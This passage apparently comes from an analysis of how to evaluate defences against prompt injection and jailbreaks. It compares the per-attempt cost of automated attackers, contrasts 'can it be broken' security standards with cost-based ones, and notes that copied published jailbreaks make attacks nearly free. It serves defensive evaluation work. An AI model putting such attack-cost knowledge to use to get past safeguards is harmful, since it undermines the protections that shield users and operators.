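Queries are also a poor unit for comparing different attackers. Damianakis and Psounis estimate that one attempt by AutoPI takes about 0.6 seconds on a graphics processor, while one by PIMiner takes about 14.5, including its share of the initial training. A hundred attempts by AutoPI can therefore take less processor time than ten by PIMiner. People make fewer attempts than software but spend much longer on each.

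Nasr and colleagues deliberately ask only whether a defence can be broken, regardless of how much work that takes. In their view, a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of ordinary processors doesn't offer the kind of security that cryptography does, where breaking a system can take more computation than anyone has. That is the right standard for a claim that a defence is secure, but it is less helpful to a company choosing between two imperfect defences. A defence that takes ten times as much work to break gives the company more time to notice the attack and respond.

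Weak attacks can still make a cost estimate too high, just as they can make a success rate too low, because the estimate describes only the cheapest attack the testers found. FAR.AI's estimates, for example, assume random combinations of known techniques. Someone with an adaptive attacker might pay much less, and someone who copies a published jailbreak would pay almost nothing.
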